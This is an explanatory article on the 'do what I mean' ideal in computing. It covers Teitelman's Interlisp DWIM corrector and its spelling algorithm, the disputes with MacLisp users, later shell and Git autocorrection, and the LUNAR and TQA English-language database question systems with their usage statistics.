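# "Do what I mean" as a design ideal in computing and AI

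## What "do what I mean" asks of a computer

"Do what I mean" (DWIM) is the ideal that a computer should act on what its user intends, not only on what the user typed. The phrase began as the name of an error corrector that Warren Teitelman wrote for the programming language Lisp in the 1960s, and programmers still use it for commands that infer from context what the user wants. The opposite policy is literal execution, in which the machine follows the input exactly, under fixed rules, or reports an error.

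In *Dangers of remove command*, a message to an Ubuntu mailing list, Gravier (2012) described a typing error he made as a system administrator, which the computer executed literally. He wanted to empty `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files, and meant to type `rm -rf /tmp/*`, but he typed `rm -rf /tmp /*`. The command `rm` deletes, `-rf` makes it go through every subdirectory without asking, and the asterisk stands for every name in the directory. Because of the extra space, the command applied to both the `/tmp` directory itself and everything at the top level of the disk. For a few seconds he wondered why there were so many temporary files. By the time he had re-read the line, `/bin` and `/etc` were gone, along with most of `/usr`.

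A colleague given that line on paper would have stopped, because nobody deletes an operating system to clear out its temporary files. The colleague sees the same characters as the computer but also knows something about what people delete and why. To meet the ideal, designers must give the machine some of that knowledge for intent inference, which means using the input and its context to estimate what the user wants done.

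In 1981, Teitelman and Larry Masinter, his colleague at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), stated the ideal in general terms. Their article, *The Interlisp Programming Environment* (reprinted in Sheil and Masinter, *Papers on Interlisp-D*, 1983), described the Lisp programming system that had come to include the error corrector. They wrote that most users thought of DWIM as a single package, but that it "embodies a pervasive philosophy of user interface design", namely that "system facilities should make reasonable interpretations when given unrecognized input". Spelling correction was only one example. The article also mentions functions that expect a list but accept a single item and treat it as a list of one. The introduction to Xerox PARC's Interlisp manual uses DWIM in the narrow sense, to mean the package that fixes misspellings and typing errors.

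Even the broad statement does not cover Gravier's case, because it applies only to input the system does not recognize, and `rm -rf /tmp /*` is a valid command.

### Four tasks under one name

Someone who wants a computer to "do what I mean" may be asking for any of four things, some of which require the computer to know much more than others. For example, an office worker might tell a human or computer assistant to "delete the old backups and logs".

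Correcting a slip is the least demanding form of "do what I mean". To correct "delete the old bakcups", a computer needs a list of words and some notion of which typing errors are common. According to the DWIM chapter of Xerox PARC's Interlisp manual, another Lisp programmer could fix a surprisingly large share of users' errors "without any information about the purpose of the program".

Choosing among meanings takes more knowledge than correcting spelling. In "old backups and logs", "old" may apply to the backups alone or to the logs as well. English grammar allows both readings, and a dictionary will not settle which is meant. The assistant has to know something about the office, for instance that somebody reads last week's logs every Monday. This problem arises as soon as people write to computers in English, but hardly ever in a formal language such as Lisp or the database language SQL,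 where the rules give every valid expression exactly one meaning.

The request also leaves out details, such as how old "old" is and which of the two servers is meant. These are omissions rather than phrases with two readings. A colleague would fill them in from custom (the office keeps ninety days) and from what the worker was doing a minute ago. Interlisp had a simple version of this. When a user omitted a parameter, the tool would fall back on a default such as the last thing it had operated on. That required a record of recent actions, but no understanding of them.

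Inferring the goal behind the request requires the most from a computer. Suppose the worker wants the files gone because the disk is full and an installation has failed. The old logs take up a few megabytes, while a forgotten video takes up half the disk. An assistant that knew the purpose would point to the video. To do so, it must know why people delete files, what else would achieve the same goal, and what this person would be sorry to lose.

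At this level, the user's instruction may also conflict with the user's purpose. An excerpt from UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) separates slips, which are unintended acts, from mistakes, which are deliberate choices based on a wrong understanding or missing information. After a slip, the input differs from the intention, so a system that repairs the input does what the user was trying to do. After a mistake, the input matches the intention but the plan is bad. A system that corrects a mistake therefore overrides a deliberate instruction to serve the user's broader goal, which some users will welcome and others will not.

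Sometimes a computer cannot infer what the user wants because the user does not yet know. In the opening essay of Sheil and Masinter's collection, Beau Sheil wrote that when clients commission large, novel programs, their statements of the problem are "really aspirations, rather than specifications". He argued that questioning them harder does not help, because they find out what they need only by trying out partial solutions.

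The four tasks require increasing amounts of knowledge, but the size of an error does not determine how much knowledge a computer needs to catch it. Gravier's accident was a one-character slip. If it had produced a misspelled command, a word list would have been enough to catch it. But it produced a valid command, so the computer would have needed some grasp of his goal to catch the mistake.

### Candidates, ranking, decision

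Whatever its task, a DWIM system must generate possible interpretations of the input, rank them, and decide whether to act on the best one, ask the user, or refuse. A system may combine these steps or do one of them crudely, but it helps to distinguish them because each can fail separately.

Suppose a user types `mr draft.txt` on a machine that has no `mr` command. A corrector can look for existing commands that a single typing error would turn into `mr`. It will find `rm`, which deletes a file, with the letters swapped. It will also find `mv`, which moves a file, and `pr`, which lays a file out for printing, each with one letter wrong. If the user meant `more draft.txt`, to read the file a screen at a time, the corrector can't suggest it, however well it ranks these candidates, because `mr` is missing two letters of `more`.

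The system ranks possible corrections using whatever evidence is available. Suppose a user types `mr` followed by one file name. `mv` ranks lower because it needs a destination as well as a source. `rm` comes first because swapping letters is a more common slip than hitting `m` for `p`, and most people type `rm` far more often than `pr`. A ranking can also be as simple as a fixed order of repairs, where the system uses the first one that fits. The procedure in the *Interlisp-D Reference Manual* largely works this way.

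Deciding whether to act is separate from finding the most likely reading, which in this example is the one that destroys the file. Wrongly running `pr` would put a few pages of text on the screen, while wrongly running `rm` might lose a week's work. The system should therefore consider both how likely each reading is and how much harm each error would do, a trade-off that designers of later assistants expressed as a formula. The course notes in UC Irvine's *Error handling* instead give a rule of thumb that the system should correct minor errors automatically, preferably pointing out the change, offer a correction for major ones, and otherwise give an error message. A system makes a silent correction when it acts on a changed reading without telling the user, and asks for confirmation when it shows its reading and waits for approval.

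Asking the user before acting also has drawbacks. A text on the Linux command line from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives an example similar to Gravier's accident. The command `rm *.txt` deletes the text files in a directory, while `rm * .txt`, with a stray space, deletes every file in it. The usual protection is to make `rm` request confirmation before each deletion. This works because the first prompt names a file the user did not expect to see. But the text calls the remedy cumbersome, since the question is usually unnecessary. The protection may also weaken with use, because a person who has typed "y" forty times today will probably type it again without reading the prompt.

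Confirmation prompts also catch slips better than mistakes. Someone who slipped sees an unfamiliar file name and stops, but someone who wrongly believes the old logs are worthless sees the names they expected and approves. People discover mistakes only through their consequences, as UXmatters notes, so a prompt that merely repeats the request comes too early to help.

When a system declines to guess what the user meant, the user gets the same result as from literal execution. For example, when none of its repairs fits, Interlisp's DWIM gives up and the ordinary error occurs, according to the *Interlisp-D Reference Manual*.

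Even when the system guesses the user's meaning correctly, it still executes instructions literally. Teitelman (1972) wrote of users addressing BBN-LISP, the forerunner of Interlisp, through an active intermediary. The guessing seems to happen in this intermediary, which chooses an interpretation of what the user typed. The interpreter then runs that version as literally as it would have run the original.

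### Why literal execution is the default

A processor carries out instructions in a fixed code, and designers of programming languages write rules that translate each valid expression into that code. Neither the code nor the rules represent the user, so a computer executes instructions literally unless someone adds a program to guess what the user meant. That program needs a stock of knowledge to use and time to run. Around 1980 the time was a real obstacle. Teitelman and Masinter thought a system could reasonably spend 50 milliseconds working out what a user meant. On a busy shared machine the same work might take five seconds, and by then most users would rather have retyped the word.

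Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, traced several classes of novice error to one "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language can intelligently interpret what the programmer writes. Novices have to unlearn this assumption to program at all. DWIM makes it partly true, which may be more awkward than if it were plainly false, because users have to find out how much the system will interpret.

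Literal execution ignores what the user meant, but it is predictable. The same command on the same files gives the same result whoever types it, so people can store it in a script and run it unattended overnight. Programmers can also trace errors to a place in the text. An interpreter that cannot find a function stops at the missing name. If a program runs but gives a wrong answer, a programmer can follow the rules through the text to find the fault. Gravier needed only one look at the line on the screen to see the space. When the system guesses what the user meant, programmers also have to consider that the text may be fine and the interpretation wrong.

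Sheil's essay describes a benefit and a drawback of stricter checking. In a conventional software project, programmers state parts of the design more than once, for instance by declaring what type of data each variable may hold, so that a mechanical check can find places where the statements disagree. This repetition protects the design from any single change, whether accidental or deliberate, so when the client changes their mind the team has to "fight their way out of their previous design". Sheil wanted looser tools for exploratory work, but he called giving up strict methods on well-defined projects "a tremendous step backwards". He was writing about the structure of programs rather than mistyped input, but the same argument applies to input. Treating it rigidly is less useful to people who are still finding out what they want than to those who already know exactly.

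### Four questions to put to any system that guesses

The question of whether a system "does what I mean" is too vague to compare a Lisp error corrector with a phone's voice assistant, so it is better to ask four narrower questions.

A designer must choose what evidence the computer uses to guess what the user means. It may use only the typed line, or also the user's recent actions, the files on the machine, or the behaviour of other people. More evidence generally improves the guesses but makes them harder to predict, because the same words may lead to a different action tomorrow.

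Another is the number of possible readings. A misspelled command resembles only a handful of valid commands, and a designer can write rules for choosing among them. A sentence of ordinary English can have more readings than anyone could list beforehand, once we count what it leaves unsaid. Handwritten rules for such input tend to be brittle, failing abruptly on inputs only slightly outside those the designers foresaw.

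It also matters whether the user sees the guess. Teitelman and Masinter accepted silent correction when the input was only slightly off. This seems reasonable when a user gives a single item in place of a list, since a notice each time would be a nuisance. But users who don't know that the system changed their input have no reason to check the change, and if the result looks plausible, an error may affect a lot of later work before anyone finds it.

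The harm done by a wrong guess depends largely on how easily the user can undo it. In a text editor with an undo command, a user who notices a bad correction can reverse it with a keystroke. Gravier had no such command for `rm`, so a wrong guess that deleted the same files would have been as permanent as the deletion caused by his stray space.

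## Interlisp's DWIM: correcting a programmer's typing

DWIM began with Teitelman's annoyance at an error message. In his 2008 memoir, *History of Interlisp*, he recalled a Fortran compiler that rejected his program because "on line 70, DIMENSION is misspelled". He had started programming in Fortran in 1960. The rejection appalled him because if the compiler could identify the word he meant, it could have accepted it and carried on. He felt like a child sent to his room by a parent. He also thought rejecting the program was a false economy, because a programmer's time is worth more than a computer's.

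He thought of a remedy later, one night while working at a Model 33 teletype, a keyboard terminal that printed on paper. Its keys were sticking and doubling letters, which produced names that Lisp did not recognise. He realised that any competent Lisp programmer watching over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, and decided that the computer should do the same.

Teitelman's memoir dates DWIM's introduction to 1970, but a blog post, The Daily Omnivore's *Do What I Mean* (2012), says he coined the term in 1966. The earlier date may fit the name or the idea better than a working program, because Teitelman joined the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) only that year and remembered the Lisp he found there as a slow, single-user toy. The program existed by July 1971, since Teitelman's 1972 paper cites a BBN manual from that month for the details of its spelling correction.

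### From a failed lookup to a guess

A Lisp program consists of nested lists in parentheses. The first item in a list normally names a function and the others are its arguments, so `(ITIMES N 3)` multiplies `N` by 3. The interpreter cannot evaluate a name that has no value (an "unbound atom") or a list whose first item is not a function. When the interpreter in BBN-LISP, and later in Interlisp, reached one of these, it called a function named FAULTEVAL or, in some cases, FAULTAPPLY. FAULTEVAL initially only produced the usual error, but users could redefine it. Turning DWIM on replaced it with a version that first tried to repair the expression.

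DWIM intervened when a lookup failed, so it did not help a programmer who typed the wrong function's name but spelled it correctly. To cover some other cases, the system's programmers made individual tools call the spelling corrector. For example, the editor called it for mistyped editing commands, and the file loader called it when it could not find a file.

When called, DWIM worked through a fixed list of repairs. *Automatic Error Correction*, the DWIM chapter of an Interlisp manual for the PDP-10 computer, gives their order. For an unbound atom, DWIM first looked for a leading quotation mark, which was a common abbreviation, and then for a formula in a more conventional notation that Teitelman had added to Lisp. Next it looked for an 8 or a 9 in the name. On the Model 33 these keys also carried the parentheses, so a user who missed the shift key would type `8CAR` instead of `(CAR`. Teitelman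 considered this error particularly nasty to fix by hand, because the missing parenthesis changes the structure of the whole expression as well as the name. DWIM called Interlisp's program editor to rearrange the expression.

If the atom was an editing command, DWIM assumed that the user wanted to edit whatever they had last worked on, and opened the editor there. It then tried any repair rule the user had written. It tried spelling correction last, starting with the variables of the function where the error had occurred and ending with a more general list. The sequence for undefined functions was similar, but it included an early spelling check against only the two words that can open a function definition. The general spelling check again came last.

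Because the order was fixed, DWIM did not compare different kinds of repair. Suppose a program has a variable `ROW8` and the programmer types `RWO8`. A person would see two swapped letters. Under the rules in the manual, DWIM would check the 8 first and propose replacing it with a left parenthesis. It always asked for approval before making this kind of repair in a program, so the programmer could refuse.

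### Measuring how close two words are

The spelling corrector took an unknown word and a list of known ones, and gave each pair a score:

closeness = 1 − (number of disagreements ÷ length of the longer word)

The usual threshold was 70%. `CONX` and `CONS` differ in one letter out of four, so their closeness is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, which is enough for a match. One wrong letter in a three-letter word gives only 67%. To make correction possible for short words, the corrector ignored certain common slips. It did not count a pair of swapped letters if that was the word's only error, so `NAD` matched `AND` at 100%. It also ignored repeated letters, so `CONNSSS` matched `CONS` at 100%. According to the manual, "certain teletype diseases" caused this stuttering, which was the trouble Teitelman had that night with the sticking keys.

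If two words tied for the highest score, the corrector returned nothing and let the error occur. `CONZ`, for example, is 75% close to both `CONS`, which builds a list, and `COND`, which chooses between alternatives. `CONX` would also tie if both words were on the list, but the manual uses it only to show the arithmetic. `VONS` differs from `CONS` by one letter and from `COND` by two, so the corrector could safely choose `CONS`.

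Unlike later probabilistic correctors, the formula ignored how often people use each word and how likely one letter is to replace another. It did have a setting for fast typists, who often swap letters, and on that setting swaps never counted as disagreements. `IPULX` was then 80% close to `IPLUS`, the function for adding whole numbers. For everyone else, the swap counted because the word also had a wrong letter, and the score fell to 60%. DWIM would therefore correct the error for a fast typist but give other users an error message.

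DWIM took recent use into account when choosing which words to compare. As someone worked, the system added the functions and variables they used to its spelling lists. Each list had a temporary part, which usually held 30 names and dropped the oldest when it was full. When DWIM corrected a misspelled name, it moved the correct name to a permanent part of the list. Its guesses therefore depended on the session. DWIM could correct `CALLLS` to `CALLS` if the user had already used the function `CALLS`, but not before then, even though the function existed.

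DWIM used these short lists because searching every name in the system would have been "intolerably slow". One page of the manual gives about 7 milliseconds for a full search of a 60-word list, and a later page gives half a second, so one of the figures is presumably out of date. Teitelman measured a long session of his own for the 1972 paper and found that the corrector compared each unknown word with only about five others, because it tried recently corrected words first and skipped words that were obviously too long or too short.

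### A function with five mistakes

The manual's main example is a function called `FACT`, which is meant to compute factorials. The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. The user types the definition badly:

`(LAMBDA (N) (COND ((ZEROP N9 1) ((T (ITIMS N (FACCT 8SUB1 N]`

The definition should return 1 if `N` is zero and otherwise multiply `N` by the factorial of `N` minus 1. The user has misspelled `ITIMES` and `FACT`, typed a 9 and an 8 instead of parentheses, and put an extra parenthesis before the `T` that introduces the "otherwise" case. The square bracket at the end is legitimate and closes all the parentheses that are still open.

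Lisp accepts this definition because it looks names up only when it runs the function. The user then asks to see the definition and types `PRETTYPRNT((FACCT]`, which contains two more misspellings. DWIM changes the first word to `PRETTYPRINT`, the function that lays out programs legibly. `FACCT` is harder to correct because asking to print a nonexistent function was not an error in Interlisp. `PRETTYPRINT` would have just reported that it could not print `FACCT`, so its programmers made `PRETTYPRINT` itself call the spelling corrector, which finds `FACT`.

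Next, the user asks for the factorial of 3. The interpreter gets stuck five times, and each time DWIM repairs the definition, prints a line about the change and lets the computation go on. The last line printed is the answer, 6. When the user looks at the function again, all five mistakes are gone:

`(LAMBDA (N) (COND ((ZEROP N) 1) (T (ITIMES N (FACT (SUB1 N]`

Resuming a computation after DWIM had repaired the program's text was sometimes risky. With one kind of misplaced parenthesis, the interpreter had already computed a value and discarded it before the error occurred. DWIM could move the parenthesis, but to continue it had to compute the value again. That might do damage if the first computation had changed something, such as by adding an entry to a table. DWIM therefore asked the user for permission to repeat the step, unless the step involved only functions on a list of those known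 to be safe.

### Asking, waiting and undoing

DWIM had two modes. In TRUSTING mode it made most corrections immediately and printed what it had done. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it showed each proposed change to a program and waited for approval. In either mode, it corrected most errors in commands typed for immediate execution without asking, and printed an equals sign and the new spelling. Treating commands differently seems sensible, since a wrong change to a program remains there for the next run, whereas a wrong change to a command affects only one operation.

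In both modes, DWIM almost always reported its changes to the user. It expanded a few abbreviations, such as the quotation mark, without a message, on the assumption that the user had typed them deliberately.

When DWIM asked for approval in CAUTIOUS mode, it waited a set time for an answer. If none came, it printed three dots and then its own answer, which was nearly always "yes". The manual shows a second run of `FACT` in this mode. The user approves the first two corrections, lets the next two go through by not answering, and refuses the fifth, at which point the computation stops at `8SUB1`. Pressing the space bar made DWIM wait indefinitely. The default was "no" for a few risky guesses, such as splitting a word in two when the first part would have had fewer than three letters.

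Teitelman remembered the default differently in his memoir, as yes or no depending on how close the match was. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual, for a later version, gives the same initial default for spelling corrections as the earlier manual, yes, though by then users could change it. Either way, the timeout suited people who left the terminal. Teitelman wrote that a user might start a computation, go for coffee and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made along the way.

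If DWIM guessed wrong, the user could type `UNDO`. This command was part of a larger facility that recorded each user action, the information needed to reverse it, and any messages displayed, including DWIM's. Users could undo an early step while keeping the later ones, which Teitelman in 2008 still considered better than what most editors offered. In 1972 he argued that the ability to undo freed people to experiment without first thinking through every consequence. He gave a similar reason for having DWIM correct typing errors. Retyping a word takes little effort, but it interrupts a programmer who is already thinking several steps ahead.

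`UNDO` could not reverse every change. The system automatically made typed commands reversible, but recording every change inside a long-running program could slow the program down. Programmers therefore had two versions of each basic operation that altered data, only one of which saved the old value. If a wrong correction led a program to run the other version, `UNDO` might be unable to restore the data.

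### Extending Lisp through its error handler

Besides handling mistakes, FAULTEVAL supported CLISP, short for Conversational Lisp, which Teitelman added in 1971. CLISP let programmers write formulas and conditions in a form closer to ordinary mathematics and English. Standard Lisp puts the function first, as in `(PLUS X Y)`, but a CLISP user could write `(X + Y)`. The interpreter would look for a function called `X`, fail to find one, and call FAULTEVAL. DWIM would then recognise the plus sign and translate the expression into standard Lisp. Loops that began with `FOR` or `WHILE` worked the same way, because neither word was the name of a function.

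DWIM was now treating deliberate input as an error to repair. This saved Teitelman from changing the language itself, but an expression's meaning could depend on what else the programmer had defined. DWIM translated `(X + Y)` only after Lisp failed to find a function called `X`, so if the programmer had defined one before first using the expression, DWIM would not translate it.

The two uses of the hook could also be combined. Steele and Gabriel's *The Evolution of Lisp* reproduces a factorial definition containing `IFFN=0`, `ESLE` in place of `ELSE`, and `N*8FACTTORIALNN-1`. Together, DWIM, CLISP and the spelling corrector could turn it into a valid function. They changed each bad expression only when the running program reached it, so a programmer who wanted to compile a function without running it first had to use a separate command, `DWIMIFY`, to make all the changes in advance.

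Teitelman later counted CLISP among the less successful features of the system, "although loved by some".

### Whether a wrong guess did harm

*Automatic Error Correction* reports that, in experience with perhaps fifty users, DWIM rarely missed an error they thought it should have caught and almost never made a wrong correction. The paper argues that even when DWIM was wrong, "no harm is done", because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. After a bad correction, the user could interrupt the computation, undo the change and make the repair they would have made without DWIM.

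The reliability of the success rate is hard to judge. For his 1972 paper, Teitelman collected statistics from eleven sessions by eight users, most of whom did not know that anyone would see the figures. He counted DWIM's spelling corrections, but the measures he listed did not include how many were wrong. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual refers to "a large number" of users instead of fifty, and it also gives no error rate.

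The earlier manual acknowledges a gap in the argument about harm in a footnote. A wrong correction might start a destructive computation, and the user might lose information before they could interrupt it, though the footnote says this had not happened yet. The later manual moves this exception into the main text and repeats the assurance. The remedy also depends on the user being there to interrupt, so it could not help someone who found the timeout convenient because they had gone for coffee.

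A well-known piece of folklore describes DWIM making a destructive correction. According to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, where he went to work in 1972. The editor there marked backup files with a dollar sign at the end of the name, and one day another programmer typed `delete *$` to delete them. There were none, so DWIM interpreted the command as `delete *`, displayed a message saying so, and began to delete every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it after losing about half a dozen files. He later said he had been tempted to tie Teitelman to a chair in front of his workstation and type `delete *$` twice.

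The entry gives neither a date nor the programmer's name, and the introduction to the Jargon File (2003) presents the collection as a record of hackers' "tradition, folklore, and humor". The story also fits poorly with the formula in the Interlisp manual, by which `*$` and `*` are only 50% close, well below the usual threshold. The command interpreter may have used a different rule, or people may have embellished the story in retelling it. Even if accurate, the story concerns a feature of the command interpreter, so it would not directly contradict the manual's statement about DWIM in Lisp.

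Still, the events it describes are the same as those in the footnote. If the system had executed the command literally, it would have produced a harmless message that there was nothing to delete. DWIM displayed its guess but acted on it at the same time, so the message could only help the user limit the damage.

### The MacLisp programmers' objections

Much of the mockery of DWIM came from users of MacLisp, the version of Lisp developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Steele and Gabriel, who both belonged to that community, record the complaint that DWIM seemed tuned to Teitelman's own typing mistakes and no one else's. Critics said the letters stood for "Do What Teitelman Means" and claimed that MacLisp followed a rival principle, DDWIDM, for "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean". The Jargon File includes the same complaint and another expansion, "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine!",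 but Steele also helped edit it, so the two sources are not fully independent.

The charge has some basis. Teitelman got the idea from his own typing on a faulty terminal, and the rules for 8 and 9 suited one arrangement of keys. When keyboards moved the parentheses to 9 and 0, DWIM had to change. But users could set which keys held the parentheses, and the separate setting for fast typists shows that Teitelman knew other people made different errors. Steele and Gabriel don't say whether the critics were right, and no one seems to have measured how well DWIM worked for different typists.

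About a dozen people from the two groups, including Teitelman and Steele, met at MIT in 1974 to look for areas of agreement. According to Steele and Gabriel, the meeting mainly showed how much the groups disagreed. Interlisp adopted a MacLisp feature that let programmers change how the system read individual characters. MacLisp adopted Interlisp's lenient rule that the first element of an empty list is an empty list, so programmers did not have to check for empty lists. Even this change was unpopular. Jon L White, who announced it to MacLisp users, told them to send complaints to Steele but doubted that complaining would help.

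MacLisp and Interlisp users disagreed over how many arguments a function should accept, and neither side would give way. A MacLisp function written for three arguments required exactly three. Interlisp let people call any function with any number, discarding extra values and filling in missing ones with `NIL`, Lisp's empty list. MacLisp users called this undisciplined and error-prone, while Interlisp users thought the strict rule awkward. Interlisp's rule also meant that accidentally leaving out an argument did not itself trigger DWIM, because Interlisp supplied `NIL` and carried on.

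These disputes reflected a disagreement about what a program is. MacLisp users treated the program as a text file, which they edited with a separate tool and then loaded into Lisp. Interlisp users treated it as the set of functions in the running system's memory. They edited it there, and the system wrote it to a file largely as a backup. DWIM depended on this arrangement. When it repaired `FACT`, it changed the function in memory and the system wrote the corrected version to the file, so the repair was permanent. If a similar tool had repaired only the running copy of a MacLisp program, the mistake would have returned the next time someone loaded the text file. Steele and Gabriel wrote that nobody wants to "acknowledge the same correction day after day".

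The disagreement was also partly about memory. Both systems ran mainly on the PDP-10, which gave Lisp about one megabyte, and MacLisp users wanted that space for their own programs. Interlisp kept its editor, error corrector and other tools in the same space as the user's work. Once MIT had built larger machines for Lisp, some people who had argued for a small system and separate tools began putting their tools inside Lisp as well.

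### Descendants in Emacs, Unix shells and Git

Most programmers today keep their programs in text files, as the MacLisp users did, and DWIM's descendants mainly help with commands. Teitelman wrote that the command history in the C shell, a Unix program that reads commands at a terminal, followed the design of Interlisp's in the late 1970s. Later shells added spelling correction. In tcsh, an extended C shell, and in zsh, users can turn on an option that compares an unknown command with the available ones and asks before running the closest. The bash shell has an option that corrects small errors in directory names without asking, but only for `cd`, the command that changes the current directory, where a wrong guess is easy to reverse.

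In the text editor Emacs, "dwim" appears in the names of commands that choose an action from the context. The command `comment-dwim` turns selected lines of a program into comments, or back into code if they are already comments. With nothing selected, it adds a comment to the current line or adjusts an existing one. In both cases the user has made no error, and Emacs uses what is selected to fill in a detail that the command leaves out.

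Git, which many programmers use to track changes to their files, combines both kinds of help. If a user asks to switch to a branch, or line of work, that exists only on a remote server, Git can automatically create a local copy, provided that only one server has a branch of that name. If several do, Git normally reports an error, much as DWIM did with the tie at `CONZ`. When a user mistypes a command, Git by default lists similar ones and runs none of them. The `help.autocorrect` setting can instead make Git display its guess, wait for a time the user has set in tenths of a second, and then run the command unless the user interrupts.

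## LUNAR and its successors: asking databases questions in English

DWIM repaired expressions that were almost valid Lisp, so its users still had to know Lisp. In 1970 the computer scientist William Woods began work on a system for people who knew no programming language. They would type questions in English, and the system would write and run the programs that answered them. Woods had just moved from Harvard to BBN, where Teitelman had developed DWIM.

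NASA had asked for LUNAR because geologists could not easily retrieve the first year's chemical analyses of the Apollo moon rocks, which the agency had put into a computer. Johnson (1985) reported in *Solving the Problem of Meaning* that, according to Woods, a geologist with a question had to find a Fortran programmer who could understand it, knew how the tables were laid out and what the fields were called, and could write a small program to fetch the answer.

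NASA wanted geologists anywhere in the country to be able to type questions such as "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" at a teletype and get answers. According to Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, anyone querying the database directly had to know which file held the figures and that the database recorded aluminum as `AL2O3` and high-alkali rocks as `TYPEAS`.

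The system, LUNAR, covered a table of 13,000 entries and an index to documents about the rocks. Its designers left scientific judgment to the scientists. The project's final report, which VICE quotes, gives "Does the moon have a hot core?" as an example of a question the system was not meant to answer.

### From a question to a program

LUNAR worked out the grammatical structure of a question, used a set of rules to turn that structure into a program, and then ran the program on the database.

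For the first step, Woods used a kind of grammar he had invented, the augmented transition network. It resembles a map of the routes through a sentence. At each point, the map shows what may come next, which can be a single word or a whole phrase with a map of its own. The parser, the program that follows the map, also records what it has found, so it can check whether a plural verb agrees with a subject several words earlier. Woods (2010), in *The Right Tools*, recalled that about 50 points and 200 connections between them could handle quite a diverse range of English.

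In the aluminum question, the grammar changed "the average concentration" into "the average of concentrations", so that later rules had to handle only one form. The resulting tree had "average" at its head, "concentrations" below it, and "aluminum" and "high-alkali rocks" below that.

This tree described the English but not the database. To connect the two, LUNAR had rules that matched pieces of a tree and produced pieces of a program. Woods illustrates them with "S10046 contains silicon", where S10046 is the number of a rock sample. The rule applies if the subject is a sample, the verb is "have" or "contain", and the object is a chemical element, oxide or isotope. In this case it produces `(CONTAIN S10046 SIO2)`. `CONTAIN` is a Lisp procedure that consults the table, and the programmers could have given it any name.

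The aluminum question needed several such rules. The rule for "what is" told the system to print whatever the rest of the question referred to. The rule for "average" called for a set of measurements, and the rule for "concentration" looked in the surrounding phrases for a substance and a kind of rock. The dictionary supplied the database's code for the substance. Woods printed the finished program for a question of the same form, about silicon in breccias, which are rocks made of broken fragments cemented together. If we substitute the codes for aluminum and high-alkali rocks, the central part becomes:

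`(AVERAGE X5 / (UNION X7 / (SEQ TYPEAS) : T ; (SETOF X6 / (DATALINE X7 OVERALL AL2O3) : T)))`

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. `DATALINE` finds the lines of the table that give the overall aluminum content of one rock, and `SETOF` collects them. `UNION` repeats this for every high-alkali rock and pools the results, and `AVERAGE` takes the mean. Each `T` means the question adds no further condition. A command around the expression prints the answer.

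People had written all the knowledge in these steps by hand: a dictionary of about 3,500 words, the grammar, the rules and the Lisp procedures. But they did not have to foresee each question, because the rules built a new program for each one out of smaller parts. Once LUNAR had a procedure for listing minerals, it could also count them, although nobody had planned for a geologist to ask how many there were. VICE's description of LUNAR as programmed with "a corpus of possible queries" is therefore misleading.

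The designers also had to decide what ambiguous English meant. LUNAR had rules to distinguish "the average concentration of silicon in breccias", which means one overall figure, from the same phrase with "in each breccia", which means a separate figure for every rock. Woods found "in every breccia" less clear and thought people slightly preferred to read it as meaning a single figure.

Laboratories had measured some rocks more than once, and LUNAR averaged all the measurements together, so a rock with ten measurements counted ten times as much as a rock with one. A geologist might have wanted each rock to count equally. The wording of the question allowed either average, and someone who saw only the answer could not tell which one LUNAR had computed.

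Grammar alone often allowed several readings. In "Give me the average analysis of breccias for all major elements", the last four words could belong with "give", "analysis" or "breccias". A person knows that chemists analyse a rock for an element, so the words go with "analysis". The demonstration version of LUNAR attached such a phrase to the nearest word that could take its preposition. If this was wrong, each later rule had to search for its missing piece in the other places it might be. Woods called this patching the system to handle a few cases rather than solving the problem. He thought the system should construct the alternative readings and choose the most plausible, but LUNAR had no general way of judging plausibility.

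### Three days with geologists

In January 1971, six months into the project, Woods's group demonstrated an early version at the Second Annual Lunar Science Conference. It was available for an hour or two a day over about three days, and by Johnson's count it received 111 requests. LUNAR answered 78% of them correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and 10% because of serious problems with parsing or interpretation.

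About 24 of the geologists' 111 requests failed. Johnson put the success rate at about 90% by counting the clerical failures, which the group soon fixed, as successes. That may be a fair estimate of what the method could do, but it overstates how often the system worked for the geologists.

The conditions favoured LUNAR in some ways. The group counted only questions about things in the database and excluded comparatives such as "greater than", which the system could not yet handle. But nobody told the geologists how to phrase their questions, and the group typed them in exactly as asked, so 78% was much harder to achieve than it would have been with questions the designers had written themselves.

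The geologists also knew what a table of rock analyses was likely to contain. A psychology student who tried LUNAR had to ask five questions before it understood one. He began with "What is the average weight of all your samples?" The grammar had no rule for "all your", and even with one the question would have failed, because the database had no weights and LUNAR had no concept of owning a sample.

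LUNAR gave users little help after a failure of this kind. If it did not recognize a word, it reported the word and let the user replace it. But if it recognized every word and still could not parse the sentence, it reported only that parsing had failed. Woods explained that the parser tried many routes through a sentence, and the one that got furthest might have gone wrong early and continued to fit words into a false reading. The system therefore could not identify which part of the sentence had caused the failure. A typing error that produced another real word could lead to the same message. Woods suggested trying similarly spelled words, much as DWIM did, but only after every parse of the original had failed.

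LUNAR never went into regular use, so nobody learned how geologists would have got on with it in their daily work.

### A year in a planning office

IBM tried a similar system, Transformational Question Answering (TQA), in a working office. In 1978 the planning department of White Plains, New York, used it to search its records of about 10,000 parcels of land. The department had reason to want it because, during the 1974 petrol shortage, staff had to search the land file by hand to find the city's petrol stations so that police could direct traffic there (Damerau, 1981, *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System*).

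TQA could answer that kind of question directly. Given "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?", it replaced "gas stations" with the city's land-use code, 553. The database had no column for location, so TQA translated location as traffic zone for the search and as address for the answer. A small set of rules written for this database made these changes.

Damerau, who worked on TQA at IBM, published a count of what happened to the year's 788 queries.

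| Event | Number | Share of queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed | 513 | 65.1% |
| Parsing failure | 147 | 18.7% |
| Word not in the dictionary | 119 | 15.1% |
| TQA asked the user to choose a meaning | 119 | 15.1% |
| Nothing in the database | 61 | 7.7% |
| Aborted, usually through a machine failure | 53 | 6.7% |
| Program error | 39 | 4.9% |
| User cancelled | 21 | 2.7% |

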